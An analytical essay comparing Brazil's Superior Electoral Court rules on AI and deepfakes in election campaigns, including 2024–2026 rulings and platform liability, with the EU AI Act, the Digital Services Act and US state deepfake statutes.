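# Brazil's 2024 electoral rules on AI and deepfakes compared with the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act and US state laws

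## The laws being compared and who has compared them

On 27 February 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) adopted the country's first rules on artificial intelligence in election campaigns. The rules ban deepfakes, meaning recordings that AI has made or altered to show a person saying or doing something. They also require labels on most other AI-made campaign material and make online platforms liable if they don't immediately take down certain content. The rules first applied to the municipal elections of October 2024, when more than 150 million Brazilians could vote for mayors and councillors in 5,568 municipalities. The TSE's president at the time was Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court.

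The European Union regulates the same kind of material through two general laws that reach far beyond elections, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Many US states have instead passed short statutes against deceptive recordings of candidates. Comparing these laws with Brazil's rules is awkward because legislatures wrote the European and American laws, while Brazil's rules came from the same court that judges election disputes.

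### Why a court writes Brazil's election rules

In Brazil the judiciary runs elections. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises the vote, rules on disputes about it and issues binding regulations before each election, and a regional electoral court (TRE) in each state applies them. In *Brazilian Judges Regulate Elections … and AI* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Lucas Conceição calls the TSE "amphibious" because it belongs to the judicial branch but also administers and regulates elections.

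The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has seven judges, of whom three come from the STF, two from the Superior Court of Justice and two are practising lawyers. Each serves a two-year term and may serve a second. According to Conceição, the short terms and mixed membership are meant to keep party preferences out of election management. The short terms also mean that the judges who adopt a rule may have left by the time it is applied. Cármen Lúcia succeeded Moraes as the court's president in June 2024, four months before the municipal vote, and by July 2026 Kassio Nunes Marques held the post. That month Moraes, acting from the STF, saw possible defiance of a court order in a video where an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsed Flávio Bolsonaro for president. Nunes Marques took the view that the use of AI cannot be criminalised, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported.

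The TSE's power to make these rules comes from three provisions cited at the head of its *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024). Article 23 of the Electoral Code lets the TSE issue whatever regulations it thinks necessary to carry out electoral law. Article 57-J of the Elections Law, which dates from a 2017 reform, requires the court to regulate online campaigning in line with the technology that exists at each election. Article 105 of the same law requires the TSE to act by 5 March of the election year, after a public hearing with the parties, and bars it from restricting rights or creating sanctions that the law does not contain. That deadline is why the resolution dates from late February. Much of the legal trouble that followed comes from the limits on rights and sanctions, because critics doubt that a resolution could create a new form of platform liability.

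Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais* that Congress adopted this mandate, article 57-J, deliberately, knowing that statutes could not keep up with the technology. Conceição argues that TSE resolutions sometimes exceed the court's legal powers. Both can be right, because a clear instruction to keep campaign rules up to date does not settle how far those rules may bind companies that are not campaigning.

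The court has used the power more boldly with each election cycle. *Current Challenges in Digital Elections* (Kira, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) traces this change from the years when Brazilian campaigns ran on free television and radio slots, which the TSE could police fairly easily. In the 2018 presidential election, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro built WhatsApp groups for audiences as narrow as diabetics or Uber drivers, and political misinformation spread through the same channels. Under the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, platforms generally became liable for users' posts only after disobeying a court order, so disputes over posts ended up before a judge. The TSE received more than 15,000 complaints about electoral disinformation in the four months before the 2022 elections.

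Brazil's Superior Electoral Court prohibited "demonstrably false" and "gravely decontextualised" claims about the electoral process in 2021. In October 2022, shortly before the presidential run-off, it gave itself the power to order immediate takedowns, to fine platforms R$100,000 to R$150,000 for each hour of delay, and to suspend platforms that repeatedly refused. The 2024 resolution added rules on AI to this framework by amending a 2019 resolution on campaign advertising. The court took up the subject again on 2 March 2026 for that year's general elections (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*).

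Congress, meanwhile, did not pass Bill 2630/2020, which Brazilians call the fake news bill. It would have required platforms to detect and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, and would have set up a council to oversee them. The Senate passed it in 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies nearly voted on it in May 2023. Kira and colleagues attribute its failure to opposition from technology companies, misinformation about the bill and political polarisation; members of Congress, especially on the right, argued that it would bring censorship. A public quarrel between Moraes and Elon Musk, the owner of X, revived the debate in April 2024, according to Congresso em Foco. But the next day, according to Congresso em Foco's *Com anuência do governo, Arthur Lira recria grupo de trabalho*, the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, announced a new working group to write the report on the bill,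 which took the bill away from its rapporteur. The bill did not advance after that.

The second bill, 2338/2023, would regulate AI in general and require labels on synthetic content. The Senate approved it in December 2024. It was still pending in November 2025, when Kira and colleagues urged Congress to adopt it.

### What Moraes did, and how he justified it

Moraes presided over the court that adopted the AI rules, but Cármen Lúcia was the rapporteur, the judge who prepares a measure and brings it to the vote.

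Moraes's own part began a year earlier. On 1 March 2023 he chaired a meeting at the TSE with Google, YouTube, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and others, according to an order he wrote as an STF justice, *INQ 4781 / DF* (2023). They discussed what he called the "criminal instrumentalisation" of their services, less than two months after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the seat of government in Brasília on 8 January. A working group followed to propose self-regulation and legislation. Medeiros (2023) reported that on 25 April Moraes gave the heads of both houses of Congress his suggestions for the fake news bill, bill 2630. Conceição writes that Moraes delivered proposals on both bills, but the document the TSE published contains amendments only to bill 2630.

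Those amendments would have made platforms jointly liable, under civil and administrative law, for failing to immediately remove four kinds of content: anti-democratic acts, false claims about the electoral process, threats of violence, and hate speech. Article 9-E of the 2024 resolution repeats these four, in places word for word, and adds a fifth, AI-manipulated content without the required label. The platform liability in Brazil's AI rules therefore began as a proposal about social media in general, which the TSE put into a resolution when Congress did not enact it.

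In December 2023 the TSE also created an expert committee on digital integrity and the transparency of platforms in elections. Moraes and Cármen Lúcia sat on it with eight others, several of them legal academics. The final text drew on the committee's advice and contributions from civil society. After the vote, Moraes warned candidates that anyone who used AI to attack an opponent could be disqualified or lose the office they had won, according to JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning*.

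Moraes gave the fullest statement of his reasons in a speech in Lisbon on 28 June 2024, a few weeks after he left the court's presidency (Moraes, 2024). He described a "new extremist digital populism" that had learned to exploit social networks, which he called "a true atomic bomb of communication". He asked for "minimalist" regulation that would make the criteria of the algorithms transparent and keep certain objectively defined content offline, and said that nobody wanted to decide which news was true. He recalled the companies telling him that their systems removed 93% of child sexual abuse material before it had received a single like. When he asked whether they could do the same with Nazi, racist and anti-democratic messages, they said they could if given objective criteria, but several would do it only if all their competitors did. Moraes asked why it should not be done if it was technologically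 possible, and said that the TSE had done this in the 2022 elections and now provided for it in its resolutions.

In the speech, Moraes argued for making platforms answerable and hardly mentioned deepfakes. He discussed AI mainly as a tool for removing content. Even his argument on liability supports a narrower rule than the one the court enacted. He compared a platform to the owner of a warehouse whose tenant is dealing drugs. The owner is not responsible while he knows nothing, but becomes responsible once he finds out and raises the rent. That standard depends on knowledge and profit, neither of which is mentioned in article 9-E.

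Moraes said only briefly of the European model that the EU had approved "two important laws" the year before and that the worldwide demand was for transparent algorithmic rules. He did not name the laws, but he probably meant the DSA and its companion on competition, the Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022 and began to apply in 2023. *Democracia e redes sociais* (Moraes, 2025) pairs the two in a section of their own and has no entry for the AI Act in its table of contents, so his European reference point was platform regulation.

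### The European and American laws

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates providers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. It exempts people who use AI for personal purposes. Article 50 requires both providers and deployers to mark or disclose certain AI-made content, whether or not an election is near. The Act also imposes stricter duties for "high-risk" systems. Conceição puts AI that campaigns use to influence voters in that class, which is broadly correct, although the Act excludes tools that only help organise a campaign and whose output voters don't see directly. He also expected the Act to become law before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, but it entered into force on 1 August, five months after the TSE's vote on the Brazilian rules.

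The DSA (Regulation 2022/2065) sets out how online platforms and other intermediaries must handle notices of illegal content and explain their decisions to users, but other EU and national laws define what is illegal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law calls very large online platforms, must also assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2024 on how to do this for elections. The DSA is the foreign law in this comparison most similar to the TSE's article 9-D, which requires platforms to assess their impact on electoral integrity in every election year.

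US law on election deepfakes comes mainly from the states. Texas and California passed the first statutes in 2019, and more than two dozen states had one by the end of 2025. Most target the person or committee that distributes a deceptive recording of a candidate, often only in a set period before the vote, and many allow the recording if it carries a disclaimer. Federal law limits what states can do. The First Amendment protects political speech, including much false speech, and Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

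### Who has compared them

Conceição wrote first, on 15 March 2024, less than three weeks after the TSE vote. His short, hostile legal essay compares the TSE's rules with the European debate and argues that the court had acted ahead of Congress, ignored the legal specialists advising it, and placed duties on platforms while overlooking the developers of AI systems. He could not assess how the rules worked because no election had yet taken place under them.

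Kira and colleagues had that evidence when they published with the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin in November 2025. They go through the 2024 resolution topic by topic and draw recommendations for Brazil and other countries. Seven of the eight authors had served on the TSE's expert committee with Moraes, which they disclose at the outset, adding that the views are their own. They therefore have first-hand knowledge of how the resolution came about and an interest in its reputation, but they still fault the court for leaving "deepfake" without a workable definition and for publishing too little about enforcement. They recommend keeping the rules for 2026, except article 9-E. They compare Brazil with other countries only briefly, mostly in a note on three models of platform liability and a warning that companies may move safety staff to places with stricter laws, such as the EU and the United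 Kingdom, to Brazil's detriment.

The 2026 study by Pontalti and colleagues is far more systematic. Published by the IDP, a teaching and research institute in Brasília, the 287-page study compares each of the platforms' duties under the TSE's rules with the DSA, the UK's Online Safety Act and India's IT Rules of 2021. The team chose the two European laws for their rigour and international influence, and India as a country of the Global South with conditions nearer to Brazil's. It recommends "co-regulation", in which the electoral courts set the goals and platforms file compliance plans that the courts can audit, and it also calls for obligations on AI companies. Two of the coordinators, Laura Schertel Mendes and Francisco Brito Cruz, sat on the TSE committee and also co-wrote the Weizenbaum paper, so agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it would be from separate teams.

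Brotas and Neves (2025), in *Regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial nas eleições/2024*, compare the TSE's resolution with the AI Act and with United Nations directives on AI. They use simple content analysis, sorting the provisions of each text by theme, and their stated aim is to identify points of convergence. This design can show that the documents share principles, but it is poorly suited to finding differences, for instance on whether a campaign may publish a deepfake at all. Another article, *The European model of digital platform regulation*, treats the DSA and the AI Act as sources for a future Brazilian statute and finds them most useful on systemic risk, content moderation and the transparency of AI systems.

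None of these works uses the US state deepfake laws as a benchmark. Kira and colleagues mention Section 230 in their note on liability, and Pontalti and colleagues left the United States out of their selection. The US side of the comparison therefore has to rest on the statutes and on US court rulings about them.

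## What counts as a deepfake, and whether it is banned or labelled

Brazil's rules let campaigns publish some AI-made material with a label and ban the rest. The EU's AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed, and most US state laws forbid them only if they deceive. How material is treated therefore depends heavily on what counts as a deepfake, and in September 2026 the TSE changed its interpretation of the term without changing the rule's wording.

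### The Brazilian text

Article 9-C, paragraph 1, of the campaign rules, as amended by the TSE in 2024, bans audio, video or both that have been digitally generated or manipulated to create, replace or alter a person's image or voice. The ban applies when the aim is to harm or favour a candidacy, whether the person is alive, dead or fictitious, and even if they consented. The paragraph does not require the clip to be convincing or to contain a false claim.

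The opening clause of the same article bans fabricated material, in any format, that spreads "notoriously untrue" or decontextualised facts capable of damaging the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. A fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe would fall under this clause, because a still picture is not a deepfake under paragraph 1, however realistic it looks. A candidate who breaks either rule can lose the right to run or, if already elected, lose office.

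Article 9-B governs other synthetic content. If AI made or manipulated a piece of campaign advertising, whoever is responsible for it must disclose this prominently and accessibly, and say which technology they used. In audio, the notice must come at the start. A still image needs a watermark and an audio description, a video needs all of these, and a leaflet needs the label on every printed side. The article exempts touch-ups to picture or sound quality, logos and similar graphics, and customary campaign devices such as montages that show a candidate and a supporter in one photograph, though they may never have posed together. Campaigns may also use labelled chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters, as long as these don't simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

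Article 9-B sets rules for labelling AI audio in campaigns, but article 9-C bans any AI-made voice, even a fictitious person's, that favours a candidate. Most campaign audio is meant to favour a candidate, so the ban covers much of what article 9-B would allow with a label. This overlap makes Kira and colleagues' objection to the definition understandable.

### The European and American definitions

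The AI Act's definition of a deepfake, in Article 3(60), has two elements that the Brazilian text lacks. The material must resemble something that exists, and it must falsely appear authentic. Article 50 requires deepfakes to be marked (paragraph 2) and disclosed (paragraph 4), with lighter duties for satire and art. These duties did not yet apply when Brazilians voted in October 2024.

A campaign that discloses its deepfake complies with article 50 of the EU AI Act. The clip presumably still counts as a deepfake after the disclosure, because otherwise disclosing it would remove the duty to disclose it. Whether the clip falsely appears authentic therefore has to be judged without the disclosure.

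The DSA doesn't ban deepfakes either. Its provision on them, article 35(1)(k), is part of the very large platforms' duty to reduce systemic risks.

| | Brazil, 2024 text | AI Act | Most US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what the clip depicts | A living, dead or fictitious person | Something that exists | A candidate |
| Realism | Not required | Must falsely appear authentic | Must be deceptive |
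| Link to an election | Must harm or favour a candidacy | None | Often applies only in a set period before the vote |
| How to publish it lawfully | No way, even with consent | Disclose it | Often, add a disclaimer |

Article 3-C, which the 2024 resolution also added, extends articles 9-B and 9-C to political and electoral content outside the official campaign, so Brazil's ban has no pre-election window like those in US state laws.

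### How the TSE narrowed the ban

For two years the missing realism requirement was the main source of dispute. In the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, the candidate Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. A judge fined him R$15,000. The regional court cancelled the fine because it could not conclude that the video had the power to help or harm anyone's candidacy.

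The fine was reinstated on appeal, and on 8 May 2026 the full Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously upheld it in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026). Leitão had argued that the video was an obvious joke with crude editing, and that regional courts generally required some realism before they called a clip a deepfake. The judges replied that the ban has an "objective nature", so manipulating a recording for electoral purposes violates it whether or not the result could mislead a voter.

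Three months later the court treated a more convincing fake more leniently. Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy allied with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had posted an Instagram video of a football match in which Lula's team beat Flávio Bolsonaro's. In the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), a provisional ruling of 14 August, the judges unanimously ordered the video's removal because it had no AI label. The rapporteur, André Mendonça, wrote that satire and football metaphors were perfectly legitimate, but that these images were too lifelike to pass as caricature and could confuse people who watch short videos with little attention.

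The order left Farias free to repost the video with a label. This is hard to reconcile with the May judgment, because a synthetic video that depicts real people and is meant to hurt a rival breaks article 9-C even if it is labelled. One judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, voted for removal but held that the video had broken both articles.

Mendonça then proposed that only audio and video realistic enough to create a false perception of authenticity should count as deepfakes, according to Fonseca (2026), in *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*. A week later, on 1 September, the court ruled in the case over an AI-generated video of Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son Flávio, shown at the Liberal Party's convention in July. The federation led by Lula's Workers' Party had asked for an urgent order against the video.

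According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), the new test requires that the content be realistic enough to simulate a real recording and that its purpose be to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or expression of a living, dead or fictitious person. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026) also reports that most of the judges required realism and verisimilitude. The court rejected the federation's request by four votes to three and held, by five votes to two, that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral advertising.

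WHIO, a US broadcaster, reported that the majority spared Flávio Bolsonaro because the video was made for a private event and was not a political ad for public airing, so its realism probably didn't decide the case. The party had streamed the convention online, but by another four-to-three vote the judges held that streaming does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning. They said courts should look at the content, language, audience and context.

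For future campaigns, the restriction to advertising may matter as much as the realism test, because parties publish plenty of material that a court might not class as advertising. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with article 3-C, which on its face extends the ban beyond the campaign period to political content in general.

Of the four judges in the September majority (Kassio Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira), all but Toffoli had joined the unanimous judgment in May, so new judges don't explain the change. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the May judgment, was among the dissenters in September.

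The ruling brings Brazil closer to the EU on realism, since Mendonça's phrase "false perception of authenticity" is almost the AI Act's wording. But the Brazilian definition still covers fictitious people, so the TSE has not adopted the EU requirement that a clip resemble something that exists. Although the TSE has narrowed its ban to something close to the set of clips that the EU requires to be disclosed, a campaign ad that meets the Brazilian definition is still unlawful.

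### Four test cases

In Brazil, a candidate who commissions a lifelike avatar of herself to read her own speeches may not use it in her advertising, even with her consent and a label. In the EU, she could publish it with a disclosure. Under most US state laws, it would be hard to call the avatar deceptive if it carried a disclaimer. Since September, a Brazilian candidate has been able to safely use a cartoon mascot to answer voters' questions, if her campaign labels it and doesn't present it as her.

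The Brazilian rule explicitly bans a party from cloning the voice of its dead founder for an advert. European law is less clear, because a deepfake must resemble something that exists. It is debatable whether a dead person meets that test, although a good clone certainly resembles existing recordings. The typical US statute wouldn't cover the advert, because the founder isn't a candidate.

The September ruling matters most for obvious cartoon satire of an opponent. In May the TSE gave no weight to humour or crude editing in Leitão's case, so a campaign had good reason to fear that an AI cartoon would count as a deepfake. It no longer does, but the campaign must still label it under article 9-B and must not use it to spread false facts. In the EU the cartoon falls outside the definition because nobody would think it authentic, and even a realistic satire would be subject to the lighter duties.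 US laws against deceptive recordings should not apply to the cartoon either.

Under article 9-B, an AI jingle needs a notice at the start, and without one it must come down. If the software invented the singer, the campaign has also synthetically created the voice of a fictitious person to favour a candidate, which article 9-C bans even with a notice. The realism test doesn't exempt the jingle, because a good synthetic voice passes for a real recording. A court probably would not disqualify anyone over a jingle, but the text allows the argument. In the EU, the invented singer isn't a deepfake because it resembles no real person, so only the marking duty in article 50(2) of the AI Act applies. A US state law about recordings of candidates would not apply.

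### The rules added in March 2026

Six months before it narrowed the ban, the TSE tightened the surrounding rules with *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which created a blackout from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. During the blackout, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is correctly labelled. Richter reported that the judges approved the blackout unanimously. The first round was on 4 October.

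Realistic deepfakes were already unlawful in campaign advertising, so the blackout matters most for material campaigns could otherwise publish, such as a labelled AI illustration or the cartoon satire above. The exemptions for retouching and montages apply to the duty to label but not to the blackout. Read literally, the blackout therefore stops a campaign from posting a new AI-sharpened portrait of its own candidate on the eve of the vote, which the drafters may not have intended. Many US state laws, by contrast, allow material with a disclaimer even inside their pre-election window.

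The same resolution introduced rules for chatbots. Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, even when a user asks. The systems may not give opinions on how to vote, or favour or disfavour a candidate "directly or indirectly". They also may not make or alter sexual images of candidates, or produce campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women. The ban on indirect favour is very wide, since a chatbot that accurately summarises a candidate's criminal convictions surely disfavours that candidate. The resolution doesn't explain how a company should handle such cases. The AI Act is more permissive, because it allows systems meant to influence voters if they meet the conditions for high-risk AI.

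A third change lets a judge reverse the burden of proof, giving reasons, where manipulation is technically hard to show. The person who published the content must then prove that it was lawful, explain at which stages they used AI, and show that the information in it is true. That last requirement makes sense for a supposed news clip but fits satire poorly, because a caricature makes no factual claim to verify. Artigo 19 (2026), a freedom-of-expression organisation, had reservations about provisions including the blackout and the reversed burden.

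### Do the Brazilian and European rules converge?

Brotas and Neves conclude that they do. They started with 132 changes the TSE made to its campaign rules and kept the 85 relevant to their subject. From the AI Act they took 80 provisions, kept 22 and split these into 36 propositions. They sorted everything into five categories inspired by UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI: safety and protection, privacy, transparency and explainability, justice, and responsibility. Transparency and safety ranked highest in the AI Act. Both were also prominent in the TSE's rules, along with responsibility, which covers what happens to those who break the rules.

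Judging by the counts, sanctions are central to the Brazilian rules and less prominent in the two researchers' selection from the AI Act, a difference they do not discuss. The "transparency" category obscures another difference because it includes both a duty to label deepfakes and a duty to label everything except deepfakes. These are opposite policies on the one kind of content that worries both legislators.

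More seriously, Brotas and Neves misread the AI Act by treating "high-risk" AI as prohibited. Because the Act classes systems for influencing elections and voting behaviour as high-risk, they infer that European law forbids such systems. They then suggest that the deepfakes banned by the TSE could fall into the same class, which makes the two regimes look alike. But the Act lists prohibited practices separately, in Article 5, and allows high-risk systems, including the election systems in point 8(b) of Annex III, if they meet its conditions. Article 50 requires people to disclose deepfakes and doesn't forbid them. The finding of convergence therefore holds for general aims such as openness about the use of AI, but not for whether a campaign may publish a deepfake.

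Brotas and Neves report that 29 people and organisations spoke at the TSE's public hearing in January 2024, and that academics from fields including law, computing and philosophy were prominent among those who asked for a total ban on deepfakes. They also report that the court accepted 90.59% of the suggestions. This figure may really be the share of rules that matched some suggestion, because it equals 77 out of 85 and their sample contains 85 TSE rules. Instituto Sivis' *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a technical note on the 2024 resolution, lists a lack of public debate among the resolution's main weaknesses.

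### Ban or label

The best argument for a ban comes from Azevedo Marques's vote in the football case. He considers it false to make a person appear to say something they never said, even if the message is true or flattering, because voters should decide based on real events and real statements. This also explains why the rule disregards consent, since an authorised avatar still says things the candidate never said. One objection is that nobody proposes to ban candidates from reading a speechwriter's text from a teleprompter, though this shows voters little more of the candidate than an avatar does.

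Mendonça observed that users see short videos out of context and with little attention, and concluded that labels were indispensable. But inattentive viewers can also miss a watermark, which is a reason to doubt that labels work. Brotas and Neves cite a further worry, that the worst effect of deepfakes may be to make people disbelieve genuine recordings. Labelling rules let campaigns publish lifelike fakes, whereas a ban lets voters assume that realistic videos from law-abiding campaigns are real. Neither approach stops anonymous forgers.

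The free-expression objection is that a ban covers harmless speech. Leitão relied on a Supreme Federal Court decision protecting satirical and exaggerated speech, and Fortaleza voters were unlikely to believe that Tom Cruise had a view on the city's mayor. The September ruling answers much of this objection by removing crude and obviously fictional clips from the ban. The May reading was far too broad, but campaigns could apply it without guessing. Judges now have to decide, often within days, whether a clip is realistic enough to be banned. Instituto Sivis had already criticised the 2024 resolution for leaving the identification of disinformation to subjective judgment, and the realism test brings some of that subjectivity into the deepfake ban, the one rule that had largely avoided it.

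In the United States, the objection has the force of constitutional law. A court struck down California's AB 2839, which targeted deceptive election deepfakes, on First Amendment grounds. Brazil's Article 9-C restricts more than such laws usually do, because it also bans flattering, truthful and authorised recordings and doesn't exempt those that carry a disclaimer. An American state could hardly defend even the narrower form of Article 9-C.

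## Who is liable: the campaign, the platform or the AI developer

Suppose that three days before a municipal election, an anonymous account on a large social network posts a fake recording of the mayor, who is running for re-election, insulting the city's teachers. Someone made it with a voice-cloning tool and didn't label it. The mayor could pursue the person who posted it, the rival who gains from it, the network, or the company behind the cloning tool. Brazilian law gives the mayor the most recourse against the network, US state laws target the person who posted the recording, and EU law places the clearest duty on the company behind the tool.

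### The anonymous poster

In Brazil the clip breaks both the labelling rule and the deepfake ban. The heaviest penalty in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) is loss of registration or office, which can only affect a candidate. A court can fine a private citizen even after the clip has been taken down. The citizen could also be prosecuted under article 323 of the Electoral Code for knowingly spreading false claims about a candidate. Brazil's constitution forbids anonymous expression, and electoral judges can order a platform to hand over account data.

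Article 33, which the TSE reworded in March 2026, exempts messages that people send privately or in restricted groups from the campaign-advertising rules. The same recording would therefore fall outside those rules if it circulated in WhatsApp family groups.

The AI Act requires the deployer of an AI system to disclose a deepfake, but its definition of deployer excludes private users. A party worker who cloned a mayor's voice for a campaign would have to disclose it, while a parent who did so at home could argue that they are exempt. Someone who only uploaded another person's clip isn't a deployer, because they never used the AI system. Where the duty doesn't apply, the mayor would have to rely on national law, usually defamation.

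American states hold the poster directly liable. Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within a set period before an election if the person knows it is a deepfake or recklessly ignores that possibility, and if it was meant to hurt a candidate or sway the result. Other states' laws differ. Texas's 2019 statute covers deepfake videos, so an audio recording alone would fall outside it. The First Amendment also protects anonymous political speech, so a targeted candidate may have to persuade a judge that the case has merit before learning the poster's name.

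### The rival candidate

If the rival reposts the recording, "I only shared it" is a poor defence, because Brazil's campaign rules presume that candidates have checked any content they use, including other people's. The 2026 rule on the burden of proof weakens the rival's position further because, as Artigo 19 points out, someone who shares or remixes a clip may be unable to find out how it was made.

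Brazil's general law on electoral abuse, Complementary Law 64 of 1990, also allows a court to unseat a candidate who directly benefited from serious abuse of the media, even if someone else committed it. One anonymous deepfake clip would rarely be enough, but a coordinated campaign might be.

Under the AI Act, the rival campaign is a deployer if it made the recording or had it made under its authority, but not if it only shared it. US state laws generally require knowledge or intent for liability. A rival campaign that only shared the recording could also invoke Section 230, which protects users as well as platforms from liability for other people's content.

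### The platform

Article 9-E makes "application providers", the Brazilian legal term for social networks and other online services, jointly liable if they don't immediately take down the types of content it lists during the election period. The mayor could therefore claim full damages from the network without finding the person who posted the content.

The clip falls under the fifth item on the list in article 9-E, which covers AI-made material that breaks the labelling rules. It doesn't clearly fall under the second item, which covers only false facts that affect the integrity of the electoral process. A smear against one candidate looks more like harm to the "balance" of the contest, which article 9-C mentions separately. The network's liability for the smear therefore rests mostly on the missing label. Oddly, under the 2024 wording, a properly labelled deepfake was illegal under article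 9-C but didn't fall under the AI item in article 9-E.

The bigger problem is the word "immediate", which Artigo 19 says could mean immediately after publication, after the platform discovers that the content is illegal, after a private notice, or after a court order. The mayor's case would be decided differently under each reading. If the duty to remove starts at publication, the network is liable almost at once and would have to scan every upload to protect itself. Article 9-E adds little to the old law if the duty starts only with a court order.

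Article 9-D requires platforms to act when they detect certain false content or when users notify them of it, even without notice from a court. A judge could apply the same trigger to article 9-E, but could also conclude that the TSE deliberately left it out of that article.

By default, EU law doesn't hold platforms liable for what users post. Article 6 of the DSA protects a platform as long as it doesn't know that the content is illegal and, once it knows, removes it "expeditiously". Article 8 forbids any general obligation to monitor posts. Article 16 requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a diligent company could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal.

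The mayor would find that test hard to meet. The network can't tell a good voice clone from a genuine recording by listening, and the missing label doesn't settle the question, since a private poster may have had no duty to add one. The mayor would need to send evidence, such as proof of being somewhere else at the time. Very large platforms must also reduce risks to elections, but that duty covers their systems as a whole and doesn't make them automatically liable for one clip.

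In the United States, Section 230 gives platforms near-immunity from liability for what their users post. It bars treating a platform as the publisher of that content, and it overrides conflicting state laws. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and to act on reports within 72 hours. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck the law down because it conflicted with Section 230. X, one of the companies that had challenged AB 2655, sued over Minnesota's law in April 2025. It argues that the state's criminal ban on disseminating deepfakes could reach platforms, in breach of Section 230 and the First Amendment.

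Congress can create removal duties that the states can't. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent. It doesn't cover other deepfakes, such as a fake speech by a mayor.

### Could the TSE create this liability?

Article 19 of the Marco Civil made platforms' liability depend on a court order, and article 57-F of the Elections Law sets a similar rule for campaign advertising. The Superior Electoral Court departed from both in article 9-E, even though its regulations are supposed to carry out statutes.

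*Judicial Activism or Democratic Safeguard?*, from CELE, a Latin American research centre on freedom of expression, sets out the critics' case that two liability regimes can't coexist and that only the legislature may choose between them. CELE also objects to the procedure. The TSE received 80 oral and 945 written contributions on its draft resolutions for 2024, but the groups that had taken part first saw article 9-E in the final text. Moraes had proposed almost the same list to Congress a year earlier, but nobody had a chance to tell the TSE why it shouldn't adopt the list by resolution.

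Supporters reply that the TSE has a duty to protect elections and that Congress had failed to act. Kira and colleagues describe the 2024 rules as a judicial attempt to fill legislative gaps, though they also report that many specialists think article 9-E arguably exceeds the court's mandate. The gap argument is strong for AI labels, on which Congress had passed nothing, but weak for platform liability, on which Congress had legislated twice and then left the law unchanged when the fake news bill stalled. The ban on new sanctions in article 105 of the Elections Law also counts against the TSE. Under the statutes in force in February 2024, the critics have the better argument.

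They also worry that platforms will remove too much. Suppose the mayor really did insult the teachers and now reports the genuine recording as a fake. Article 9-E penalises a network for leaving a fake online but not for removing a genuine clip, so a cautious company will remove it. Conceição, on Verfassungsblog, adds that platforms may respond with automated filters that leave up some fakes and remove some genuine content, perhaps making more mistakes against one side of politics. These predictions are based on incentives. No court is known to have applied article 9-E in 2024, so there is little evidence yet of how companies respond to it.

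### The Supreme Court's new general rule

Article 9-E had departed from article 19 of the Marco Civil. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court (STF) held article 19 partly unconstitutional by eight votes to three, according to the STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*.

The ruling replaced the single rule with several:

- For most illegal content, a platform becomes liable if it fails to act after a private notice.
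- For attacks on a person's honour, such as defamation, it still becomes liable only after disobeying a court order.
- For paid posts and artificially spread content, the platform can be liable without any notice unless it shows that it acted diligently.
- For a list of very serious content, including antidemocratic acts and incitement to discrimination, it must take preventive measures and is liable if its system fails.

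The cloned recording attributes false and damaging words to the mayor, so it is an attack on the mayor's honour. Under the general rule, the mayor would probably still need a court order. Article 9-E might remove that requirement, so it matters a great deal whether the article survived the ruling.

The 2025 ruling contains an express reservation for electoral legislation and the TSE's regulations. Kira and colleagues read this as protecting the TSE's power to develop its own approach to elections. Their reading is fair, but the reservation doesn't establish that article 9-E is valid. It also covers the electoral statutes, including article 57-F, with its court-order model, so the STF has not resolved the conflict between the two articles.

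The ruling does weaken the critics' argument in another way. The STF found that requiring a court order gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Artigo 19 argues that the same reasoning applies to the electoral provisions that copied the old rule. If a court agreed, it could set those provisions aside, and article 9-E would no longer contradict them.

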